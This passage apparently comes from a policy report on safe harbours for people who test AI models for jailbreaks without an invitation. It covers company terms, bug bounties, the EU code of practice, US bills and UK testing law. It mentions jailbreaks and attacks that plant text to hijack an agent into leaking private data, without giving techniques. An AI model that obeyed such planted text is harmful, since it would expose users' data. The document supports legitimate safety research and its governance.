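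- The company treats the research as authorised, which removes its own claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.
- It gives up any claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for bypassing technical protections.
- It waives the parts of its terms and usage policy that forbid the research, but only for that research.

The waiver probably matters most to people who test jailbreaks, because a jailbreak from a valid account is more clearly a breach of the usage policy than of either statute.

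In return, researchers test only the systems the policy covers. They avoid disrupting the service and do not go looking for other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, they stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete their copies of the data. They keep the details of any flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Researchers don't have to apply for protection in advance, because it depends on what they do rather than who they are. A company that thinks a researcher broke the rules can still sue, and the researcher then has to justify the work in court.

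Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition for a safe harbour was that companies should not be the only judges of good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both offered safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company with that power can decide after reading the findings, and if they are embarrassing, it has a motive to conclude that the researcher acted in bad faith. This makes the promise least reliable for researchers with embarrassing findings, who are the most likely to need it.

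### How the technical safe harbour would work

A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to design, because a company has to decide quickly whether to block a suspicious account, while a court can take months to examine a researcher's conduct. A researcher's prompts can also look exactly like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues suggested that an independent party review researchers either before they start testing or after their accounts are suspended.

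In the version with advance review, the company gives a university, nonprofit or government body keys to its API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model. That organisation decides which researchers may use the keys. The company can trace each request to the organisation, which is responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role between Meta and researchers studying its social media data.

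A company could undermine the safe harbour by choosing a few friendly partners and leaving out its critics. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, to help choose the partners.

The alternative is an appeals process. The proposal sketches it roughly like this:

1. Before testing, the researcher registers a name, an API key, an affiliation, a timetable and the sensitive topics that the work will involve.
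2. The researcher reports any flaws through the same platform, so that the company can match them to the registered project.
3. If the company's monitoring flags the account, staff look for a registration. If there is none, they can suspend the account.
4. If there is one, they check that the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, has kept to the plan and has followed the disclosure rules.
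5. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account, but they then explain why to the institution or the researcher's supervisor.
6. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who decides within a fixed time such as 30 days.

Having institutions vouch for testers would suit a doctoral student with a supervisor and a university email address. It would do much less for Southen, or for a self-taught engineer like Humpich working alone at home. The legal safe harbour would protect them if they followed the rules, but they could still lose their accounts because no institution had vouched for them. A nonprofit could vouch for independent testers, though it would be taking responsibility for people it might barely know.

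### The evidence behind the proposal

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024. The table shows what they found then; the terms have changed since.

| Company | Safe harbour for researchers | Explained blocked requests | Appeal against enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | No | Yes |
| Google | None | In part | None found |
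| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | None found |
| Inflection | None | In part | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | None found |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but allowed stress testing if the tester reported the results | No | None found |

The proposal's most direct known effect on a company came in January 2024, when OpenAI added academic safety research to its policy wording after reading an early draft. It remained unclear exactly which work the new wording covered.

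Midjourney had an appeals process but still made more of the suspensions that Longpre and colleagues knew of than any other company. The group withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check how many suspensions there were or whether the companies had good reasons for them. The group also acknowledged that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

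The proposal describes several ways the rules discouraged research, besides making researchers cautious about testing and publishing, which also came up in the copyright review. People with contacts at a company seemed to get into its researcher programme more easily, while others applied and heard nothing. Some researchers might stick to text because images or tools would produce more shocking results. Researchers also disagreed about basic questions, such as whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts they had used.

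These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, not a survey, so they cannot show how common the problems were. They may understate the problems, because people too frightened to start this research were not part of the discussions.

### Objections to a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues conceded that they had not fully answered the arguments against their proposal and that its effects on misuse needed more study.

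Attackers might pretend to be researchers. This would be difficult in a lawsuit, because the court would look at what the person did. Somebody who used a model to write fraudulent emails and then sent them could not pass this off as testing. Protecting accounts is riskier, since the company may have to decide before any harm is visible. Advance registration reduces this risk by stopping an attacker from inventing a research project after being caught, but a patient attacker could still register a false project or steal a real researcher's key.

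The proposal would let companies keep all their monitoring, although they might fear otherwise. They could still suspend unregistered accounts at once, but when a registered account set off an alarm, staff would have to spend time checking it first. If the account belonged to an attacker, the delay could be harmful. Giving more people access also makes it harder to protect trade secrets and to ensure that everyone follows the disclosure rules. These problems should be manageable if few people register and the company can still suspend an account in an emergency.

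Publishing a flaw can help attackers. Klyman and colleagues replied that foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway, and that safety testing adds no risk. The first point is plausible, at least for well-funded adversaries, but the second is too strong. Less than nine months later, Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, noted that similar models often share a flaw, so publishing it before it is fixed can increase the risk. Waiting 90 days protects the company that received the report, but not a competitor that has the same flaw and was never told. This is a good reason to tell more companies before publication, but not a reason to prevent the research.

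Finally, companies can argue that they already invite outsiders to test their models, but invited testing is a poor substitute for uninvited testing because the companies choose whom to invite and what to show them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) noted in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. In October 2026, Aswad questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight. Invited evaluators can do some work that uninvited testers cannot, such as testing a version of a model without its usual safeguards. But uninvited testers can examine the product that the public uses, at a time the company did not choose, and can ask questions the company would rather avoid.

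A more practical problem was that companies had little reason to agree. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, Klyman and colleagues wrote that few had done so. Several companies had told them that they would not change their policies until the government made them. This was a serious problem for a proposal that relied on voluntary promises, and it led three of its authors to turn to Congress.

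### Reporting flaws to more than one company

In March 2025, 34 authors, again led by Longpre, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They came from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, but this does not mean that either company adopted the plan. According to Longpre and Appel's summary, the paper distinguishes testing by the company itself, by contractors and by third parties who have no contract with the company. It is mainly about third parties, so it clearly covers uninvited researchers.

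It also puts the burden of proof more firmly on companies, which would promise not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher had broken their testing rules. A researcher would not have to prove good faith just because a company was suspicious.

The other proposals deal with what happens after someone finds a flaw. Researchers would fill in a standard report with a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and, for harmful answers, how often they occur. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to every company affected, and to government agencies where appropriate, and set a date for publication. In Humpich's case, such a centre could at least have testified about his disclosure.

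Companies would also accept anonymous reports. Anonymity protects people who fear a lawsuit, but the 2024 plan for protecting accounts asks researchers to register their names in advance, so a tester may have to choose between staying anonymous and asking the company to keep their account open.

### The conditions proposed in 2026

By January 2026, much of the discussion had moved to professional auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that outside auditors examine leading AI companies using confidential information, much as accountants examine a company's books. One of its eight recommendations is a safe harbour that explicitly covers independent researchers as well as auditors.

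It keeps both parts of the 2024 proposal but stresses that protection should be limited. Testers must follow the company's published rules, disclose flaws responsibly, and not misuse sensitive information or break other laws. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. This is easier for companies to accept but puts more of the burden on testers than the 2025 paper does, so a careful researcher should keep records of every test.

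Brundage and colleagues also worried about people harmed by a model that an auditor had approved. If the law shielded the auditor, and the auditor and developer blamed each other, the victims might have nobody to sue. They wanted any safe harbour to avoid this gap. The concern applies mainly to auditors, because people may rely on an auditor's approval when they decide to use a model, whereas an uninvited tester who reports a flaw has not told anyone that the model is safe.

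A company could begin without legislation by posting on its website its permission to test, a reporting address and a promise not to retaliate. But the recommendation depends on published rules, so if a company publishes none, an uninvited tester probably has no protection.

### The European code

The European Union has come closer to putting the idea into practice. Its final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (July 2025) helps companies that develop general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies can follow the code or show that they comply in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

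Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security promise to give enough independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. This includes the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe enough. The companies also promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or publishing. This covers both lawsuits and account closures, as Longpre and colleagues had wanted.

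An evaluator keeps this protection by meeting five conditions:

- They do not deliberately disrupt the model's service without permission.
- They do not deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across any, they keep only what they need, share none of it and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They do not deliberately use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public.
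- They do not use their findings to threaten the company or anyone else.
- They follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

Thirty business days is about six weeks, less than half the usual 90 days. The condition about threats is narrower than the Belgian and Portuguese rules on payment, because evaluators who ask for money break it only if they also make a threat. None of the other conditions mentions payment.

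The code's main limitation is that companies choose the evaluators. They publish criteria and assess applications. Outsiders can apply, which is fairer than relying on personal contacts, but the promise against retaliation protects only the evaluators a company accepts. An uninvited tester could follow all five conditions and still have no protection under the code. The code lists bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and support for independent researchers only as examples of what a company might do.

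A separate part of the code covers formal risk assessments. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises it as a duty to have qualified outside evaluators assess a model, unless the model is comparably safe or the company cannot find such evaluators after reasonable efforts. This duty also does not protect someone who tests without an invitation.

### American bills that protect someone else

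Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to add AI research to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill with a safe harbour for people who study social media. They thought the bill as written probably did not cover the services through which people use AI models. They also wanted the Defense Department's bug bounty for AI models to pay for reports of unsafe behaviour as well as security flaws. Their memo includes draft wording only for the bounty.

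Several later American bills use the term "safe harbor" or a similar idea, but to protect the companies that develop AI:

- The federal RISE Act would limit developers' liability in return for disclosing more about their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*.
- California's SB 813 would have given companies some protection from liability if an independent organisation certified them. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that it stalled in 2025 and that its supporters planned to try again.
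- Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supports, would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

These bills could give companies a reason to accept outside checks, but they would protect companies from claims by people their models had harmed. Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect researchers from the companies, and a state could pass all of these bills without giving any new protection to someone who tests a model uninvited.

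The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has provisions on independent verification and whistleblowers. Whistleblower laws normally protect people who work for a company, so they would not help most outside testers. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require a yearly report on whether auditors remain independent of AI companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A June amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would let organisations share information about AI security risks in good faith without breaching antitrust law, but antitrust law is rarely a legal risk for a lone tester. It is unclear whether any American bill or state law would protect uninvited testers of AI models from lawsuits or closed accounts.

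### Why a hired auditor needs less protection

The US government has instead encouraged companies to hire people to check their models. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though later reports name SpaceX in place of xAI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

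On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. None of the commitments with a deadline concerns researchers the companies have not hired.

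If the model provider in the pharmacy example hired an audit firm to run the same test as Nadia, the firm's legal position would be different from hers. The contract would authorise the firm's access and override any part of the usage policy that forbids the test. The provider would set up the firm's account and expect strange requests from it, so it would have no reason to close the account. Nadia has none of these arrangements, so she needs a safe harbour to give her roughly what the contract would give the firm.

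| | Hired auditor | Evaluator accepted under the EU code | Uninvited tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of permission | A contract | A successful application | None, unless the company has published a policy |
| Access | Whatever the contract allows, including confidential information | The released model and usually a version with fewer safeguards | Whatever an ordinary customer can use |
| Publication | As the contract allows | Usually within 30 business days of telling the company | The tester decides, at their own legal risk |
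| Main danger | A dispute over the report, or losing future work | Retaliation, which the company has promised to avoid | A lawsuit or a closed account |

Auditors can still get into legal trouble. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that sues an auditor because an honest but critical report has hurt its share price. Audit firms usually have far less money than the companies they examine, so they might refuse to work on the riskiest models. A safe harbour could help, but it would have to cover the auditor's conclusions, whereas Nadia needs protection for the test itself.

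Auditors also give up some independence in return for their legal security. Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and they call for exploring other ways to pay for audits. An uninvited tester has no contract to lose and can publish a finding that the company would have kept out of an audit. Hiring an auditor under the accord does not remove the risks that uninvited testers face, and the company can still close their accounts.

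## What model providers promise researchers now

A tester without a contract depends on the model provider's published terms of service, usage policy and rules for reporting flaws. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, are unusually explicit. They forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", in the same list as weapons development and real-money gambling.

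The ban on circumventing safeguards covers almost any jailbreak. The ban on unsolicited testing seems to cover Nadia, the engineer in the pharmacy example, when she repeats her test on the provider's own model. The policy does not define "unsolicited", but tests that OpenAI invites through a bug bounty presumably don't count. The policy also lets customers use the models for research and benchmarking within limits. Measuring how well a model answers ordinary medical questions should be allowed, but it's unclear whether measuring how often it refuses dangerous requests would be.

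The ban on safety testing is probably not new, since OpenAI's summary of its October 2026 changes mentions training other models, children, high-stakes uses and national security, but not safety testing. OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case to specific partners for an approved use.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, also prohibit bypassing "safety mitigations". OpenAI may suspend an account if the user breaks the terms or if their use could cause risk or harm to anyone. The user can appeal, but only to OpenAI's support team.

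A user who wants to take the matter further must normally go to private arbitration, unless they opted out within 30 days of opening the account. OpenAI limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, so a researcher who loses months of work along with an account has little to gain from a legal challenge. Either side can still ask a court to stop unauthorised use of the service, so OpenAI could take a persistent tester to court.

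### The other companies' terms

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the November 2025 terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. All five prohibited abusing the platform, and these rules often covered breaching a model's guardrails or getting round a ban. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would prohibit independent research on how easily users can breach guardrails, whether or not the researchers called it red teaming.

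The terms differed mainly in detail. Anthropic's were the longest and most specific. Google split its rules between a general policy on generative AI and separate terms for programmers, which made it hard to tell which applied. DeepSeek had a short, loosely organised list of forbidden uses. A short list gives a researcher less to cite when the company objects, even though it may look more permissive.

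Providers also differ on where disputes are heard. Davidson and colleagues note that xAI's terms send disputes to Texas and DeepSeek's to Hangzhou. A researcher in Paris who tried the same jailbreak on both companies' models could face disputes in two foreign legal systems.

It is unclear whether Google, xAI or DeepSeek now promises not to sue people who study jailbreaks, or what Meta promises them. In early 2024 Google had no safe harbour for researchers, and Meta's covered only security research.

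Davidson and colleagues propose that companies add a standard "Research Use" section to their terms, modelled on the licences that let academics use commercial software and data. The section would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. This would suit universities, which already have ethics committees, but an independent tester would need to find someone to oversee the work.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

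OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detail about outside testing. The table combines their general terms with their rules for reporting flaws. Some of OpenAI's entries come from a July 2024 copy of its bug bounty rules, and it is unclear whether those parts are still in force.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May an uninvited tester try jailbreaks? | No | The disclosure policy excludes such tests, but the company welcomes reports |
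| Does the company promise not to sue? | For security research and, in July 2024, for research on model behaviour | For security research |
| Does it promise to keep the account open? | No, but the user can appeal to the company | Not in its disclosure or bounty rules |
| Who judges good faith? | Unclear | Anthropic alone |
| When may the researcher publish? | In July 2024, once OpenAI agreed, which it aimed to do within 90 days | Once Anthropic has confirmed in writing |
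| Does it pay for jailbreaks? | Up to $50,000, for accepted applicants only | Up to $35,000, for accepted applicants only |

Under the rules of its public bug bounty, dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic will generally presume that researchers who follow the policy acted in good faith. If the company later changes the policy, the old version still applies to flaws already reported. But Anthropic keeps, as it did in early 2024, "final and sole discretion" over whether someone acted in good faith.

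Under the same rules, Anthropic asks researchers to open their test accounts with an email address supplied by HackerOne, the platform that runs the bounty, and to label their requests with their username. Anthropic can then tell a researcher's traffic from an attacker's. This resembles the advance registration that Longpre and colleagues proposed to protect accounts, and it may well prevent some mistaken suspensions. However, Anthropic does not promise in these rules that a labelled account will stay open.

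### How a bounty's scope can exclude a jailbreak

Every bug bounty has a scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw it covers. The scope often determines what the company will pay for, what it permits people to test, and what it promises not to sue over. A company that leaves out jailbreaks because it does not want to pay for them may therefore also leave the people who find them without permission or legal protection.

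Companies have good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI explained that problems with a model's safety "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". An engineer can correct a badly configured server, but a model that gives one forbidden answer may need new training, and even then a slightly different prompt might get the same answer. A company that paid for each variation could spend a great deal without making the model much safer.

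This justifies refusing to pay for a report, but not suing the person who sends it. OpenAI's 2024 rules excluded jailbreaks from rewards but still extended the safe harbour to research on model behaviour that followed the policy. The rules also overrode any conflicting agreement. If that wording still applies, a tester could cite it against a claim based on the 2026 ban on unsolicited testing. Because this is uncertain, a cautious tester would ask OpenAI first.

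Anthropic's rules give less protection to someone who finds a jailbreak. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models." The promise not to sue applies to research that follows the policy, so it probably does not protect jailbreak tests. Yet the policy also invites people to email jailbreaks to the company, with enough detail for its staff to reproduce them. A finder would have difficulty providing that detail without having run the test. The finder could argue that the invitation implied permission, and a court might agree, but a written promise would be much safer.

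Both companies have opened other channels for reporting AI flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers, for example, ways of evading account bans, and text that an attacker plants to take over another user's AI agent and make it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, but OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix.

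This bounty gives people who find flaws in AI agents an obvious place to report them. Someone who found that a chatbot gave worse medical advice to women would have a harder time, because the remedy might be a long research project rather than a discrete fix.

Google also divides flaws this way. In their FLARE-AI survey, Longpre and colleagues found that Google defined four kinds of prompt attack in its AI vulnerability bounty but accepted only three, and sent people with content violations to other channels. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy on assigning CVE numbers, the identifiers used in a public catalogue of security flaws. A researcher who reports a jailbreak therefore cannot expect OpenAI to create the kind of public record that a software vulnerability might get.

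### Paid jailbreak testing under secrecy

The largest rewards for jailbreaks are in private programmes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. The company mainly wants techniques that elicit detailed, harmful information about biological threats. People have to apply, and those accepted get a set of test questions and free access to a version of the model with the current safeguards.

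OpenAI has a similar programme. In July, it made the programme permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Testers in an earlier round had to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five of the company's questions on biological safety (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

Both companies require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic may publish the data participants submit.

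Secrecy is easy to justify while a jailbreak still works. A technique that reliably extracts dangerous biological information could do serious harm if published, and even after the developer blocks it, it might help an attacker find a new one. It is harder to justify permanently withholding less sensitive facts, such as how many testers succeeded and how long the developer took to respond. Participants who think a safeguard is much weaker than its developer has claimed may be unable to explain why in public.

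The agreements can also delay warnings to other companies whose models have the same flaw. Under its public bounty, Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws to other organisations. But its private programme forbids participants from disclosing a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, so they would apparently have to ask before warning a competitor.

An ordinary jailbreak may not fit any of these channels. Suppose Ravi, a pharmacist, finds that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine when he rewords his question. He tries a few more medicines to see how widespread the problem is.

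- **Security bounty:** The company rejects the report because the problem concerns what the model wrote.
- **Safety bounty:** Jailbreaks are out of scope. He could argue that users might come to direct harm, but he would also need to suggest a clear fix.
- **Private jailbreak programme:** Ravi has not been accepted, and his finding is neither universal nor about biological threats.
- **Feedback form or safety email address:** The company accepts his report, but he gets no payment and perhaps no promise about his account.

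Ravi may already have broken the usage policy by the time he looks up the rules. If he had applied to a private programme first, it would have protected only the work the company wanted done.

The companies also choose who takes part. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. It runs a separate network of outside red teamers, whom it selects and assigns to projects. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

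### HackerOne's standard promise

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced a safe harbour for AI research, a promise that any company on its platform can adopt. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that without further guidance from the Justice Department, the industry had to do the groundwork itself.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* makes three commitments to good-faith researchers:

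- It exempts their work, on a limited basis, from terms and usage policies that would interfere with it.
- It will not sue or report them, even if they bypass technical protections.
- If someone else takes legal action, it will make their good faith known when they ask it to.

These commitments closely follow the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. They define good-faith research more broadly than the Justice Department does. Their definition includes testing for an "unintended outcome" as well as a flaw or vulnerability, so it should cover biased answers and jailbreaks. It also drops the requirement that testing be the researcher's sole purpose. A researcher who hopes to publish a paper or win a bounty therefore has less to worry about, although the results must still serve mainly to improve security or safety.

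The statement contains no express promise to keep a researcher's account open. The exemption from the usage policy removes the most obvious reason for closing an account, but an automated system might suspend it before anyone checks. The statement also contains nothing about publication. It covers research that the tester has reported to the company, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers an unreported test that found nothing.

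HackerOne explains in its guide for companies that adopting the safe harbour does not change what a bounty covers, so a company could adopt the statement and still leave its chatbot off the list of systems open to testing. The statement applies to AI systems that the company owns or controls, but it also refers to "the AI system in scope", so a researcher should check both the statement and the list.

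The guide is firmer than Anthropic about how companies should judge good faith. It advises them not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, to rely on accepted best practice if the two sides disagree, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. This is good advice, but a researcher might have trouble enforcing it because it appears in the guide and not in the promise itself.

It is unclear which companies have adopted the statement. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but does not name any adopters. The May 2026 record of Anthropic's public bounty has no entry in the field for AI safe harbour, which suggests that Anthropic had not adopted it for that programme. OpenAI runs its public bounties through Bugcrowd, a competing platform, but could publish similar wording of its own.

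HackerOne's default settings probably slow adoption of its AI safe harbour. A company has to switch it on, whereas the older safe harbour for security research applies automatically to every new programme. A company that keeps the defaults therefore protects people who test its website but not people who test its model.

### Where to send a report

Even a researcher with legal protection has to find the right place to report a flaw. For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues studied 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, public databases and security organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or which channel to use for which flaw.

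Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's, the CERT Coordination Center's and the AI Incident Database's. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The reporting forms ranged from seven fields, for OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd, to 53, for a system run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

The eight include systems run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A researcher who wants every affected company to know usually has to fill in a separate form for each.

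To improve on this, the group consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Academic researchers were the largest category, with 14 people, and nine people came from AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Researchers tried early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They wanted a short form, but the people who handle reports wanted more detail.

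The resulting form has six required questions and up to 30 in all, and shows people only those that apply to their case. They can download the finished report without giving their name or leaving a copy on the server, or send it to several developers and security organisations at once. The form would spare Ravi from searching for the right department, but it would not change what each company may do to him after reading his report.

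### Known action against testers

In most documented cases of a company acting against someone who tested its models, the company closed or suspended the person's account. Longpre and colleagues reported such suspensions in 2024. The companies' reasons are mostly unknown, so it is hard to tell whether they misunderstood the research, applied their terms deliberately or never had a person look at the account.

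OpenAI's usual threat is still to close accounts. On its community safety page, it lists attempts to circumvent its safeguards among the uses it may prohibit, along with terrorism and weapons development, and says it works hard to enforce its policies. The page is mainly about preventing violence, but a researcher testing the safeguards against violence may send the same prompts as someone planning an attack.

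Researchers may also worry about their careers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the 2024 proposal, mentions the fear that breaking a company's rules could cost someone the chance to work there. This could matter a good deal to a doctoral student, since the leading AI companies employ many people in the field. No safe harbour can prevent companies from rejecting applicants for this reason, because a company does not have to explain why it did not hire someone.

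*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. Programmes that companies have opened since then give testers more ways to get paid, but do less for those who test without an invitation.

It is unclear whether any prosecutor has charged someone for jailbreak research or any model provider has sued over it. Even if nobody has, that would be weak evidence that the research is lawful. A provider that dislikes a test can close the account in minutes at almost no cost, so it has little reason to pay lawyers to argue an uncertain case. A conviction for using a jailbroken model to commit fraud would not settle whether jailbreak research is lawful, because the offence would be the fraud.

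### A published price

Humpich had no bounty to apply for in 1998, so he had to name his own price if he wanted money. Someone who claims a bounty is accepting the company's offer.

A bounty's terms can also specify in advance how the finder should prove the flaw, whereas Humpich had no such rules to follow. Anthropic requires a working demonstration with each security report and limits it to what is reasonably necessary to show that the flaw exists.

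The rewards are lower than what Humpich asked for, however. The lowest reported figure for his request, 2 million francs, was then worth roughly $300,000, or six times OpenAI's top reward for a jailbreak, without adjusting for inflation. Most payments are far smaller than that top reward. A few days after OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty, the technology news site DIGIT reported that the program had paid for two reports, at an average of $500. OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws, and its payments over the previous three months averaged about $591.

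Someone who finds a flaw outside the published list is closer to Humpich's position. OpenAI requires people who report security incidents to share their information unconditionally. Anthropic forbids researchers to demand payment as a condition of disclosure, and HackerOne's statement lists withholding findings until paid as an example of conduct that may not be in good faith. The finder can disclose the details and hope for a discretionary reward, or demand payment first and risk losing the safe harbour.

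Humpich might have struggled to join one of the private programmes. He had no affiliation in card security, and his best evidence of experience would have been his work on the terminal, for which the court later convicted him.

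## When the test itself can produce illegal material

A model provider can promise not to sue testers and can keep their accounts open, but it cannot excuse a crime against someone else. The clearest example is a test of whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material. If the safeguards fail, the test creates an image that may be illegal to make or possess.

Offenders already use image models to make child abuse images. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and has them removed. The charity acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most serious category rose from 2,621 to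 3,086.

### Why a good purpose may not be enough

The owner's permission determines whether access to a model is unauthorised, but it does not affect the laws on child abuse images, which protect children and not the model's owner. Offenders often start from pictures of real children, so even an artificial image can have a real victim. These laws are meant to stop the images from existing at all, which leaves little room for considering why someone made them.

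The law firm CMS (2025) summarises British law as making it an offence to create or possess this material "regardless of intent". That is roughly right about motive, but the law allows some defences. A person who possessed or showed an image can try to prove a legitimate reason for doing so. The defence for making an image is narrower, because the Protection of Children Act 1978 requires the maker to prove that it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Safety testing arguably helps to prevent crime, but a tester might have to argue this as the defendant in a criminal trial.

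The UK government's public announcement said that developers "can't carry out safety testing" because of criminal liability. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which the Home Office wrote for Parliament, made the weaker claim that companies were either legally blocked or faced significant legal risk. The weaker claim fits the law better, since a tester could argue that the testing was lawful but couldn't count on winning.

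Even an uncertain risk is enough to stop most people. A company's lawyers have little reason to approve a test that could lead to a police investigation of its staff. An independent tester is worse off, with no legal department and perhaps illegal images on a home computer. Even a tester who is acquitted could lose their job and reputation.

### What companies do instead

Companies can reduce the risk without making an illegal image. They can remove known abuse images from their training data, refuse requests for such material and scan the model's output before a user sees it. They can also test whether a filter rejects a written request without letting the model generate an image. In 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Stability AI and other companies committed to such measures under principles drawn up by Thorn, an American child-safety charity.

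These measures are useful, but they only partly answer the main question. A filter may stop every request on a company's list and still miss one that nobody thought of. The Home Office memorandum says that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or verify that a repair works. That is slightly overstated, because developers can learn something from blocked requests and users' reports, though a user's report often means that the image already exists.

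### The British testing defence

The United Kingdom has chosen to let the government authorise particular testers. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, to create defences for authorised people who test whether technology can produce prohibited material or investigate whether someone built or adapted the technology for that purpose. The power covers child abuse images, extreme pornography, and intimate images made or shared without consent.

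The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* described a plan to test models before their release. The Act does not limit testing to that stage, so the minister could also authorise tests of models the public already uses.

The Act does not restrict whom the minister may choose. In its announcement, the government mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and the memorandum also included officials in government departments. An independent researcher could in principle be chosen, but the Technology Secretary spoke of empowering "trusted organisations", which suggests that individuals will find it difficult to be chosen.

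The minister makes the detailed rules in regulations, which may include:

- **Conditions:** The minister may set conditions for each tester, and may change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.
- **Penalties:** A tester who breaks a condition may commit a new offence, punishable by a fine.
- **Fees:** The minister may charge testers to recover the cost of running the scheme. A large company would hardly notice, but a small research group might.

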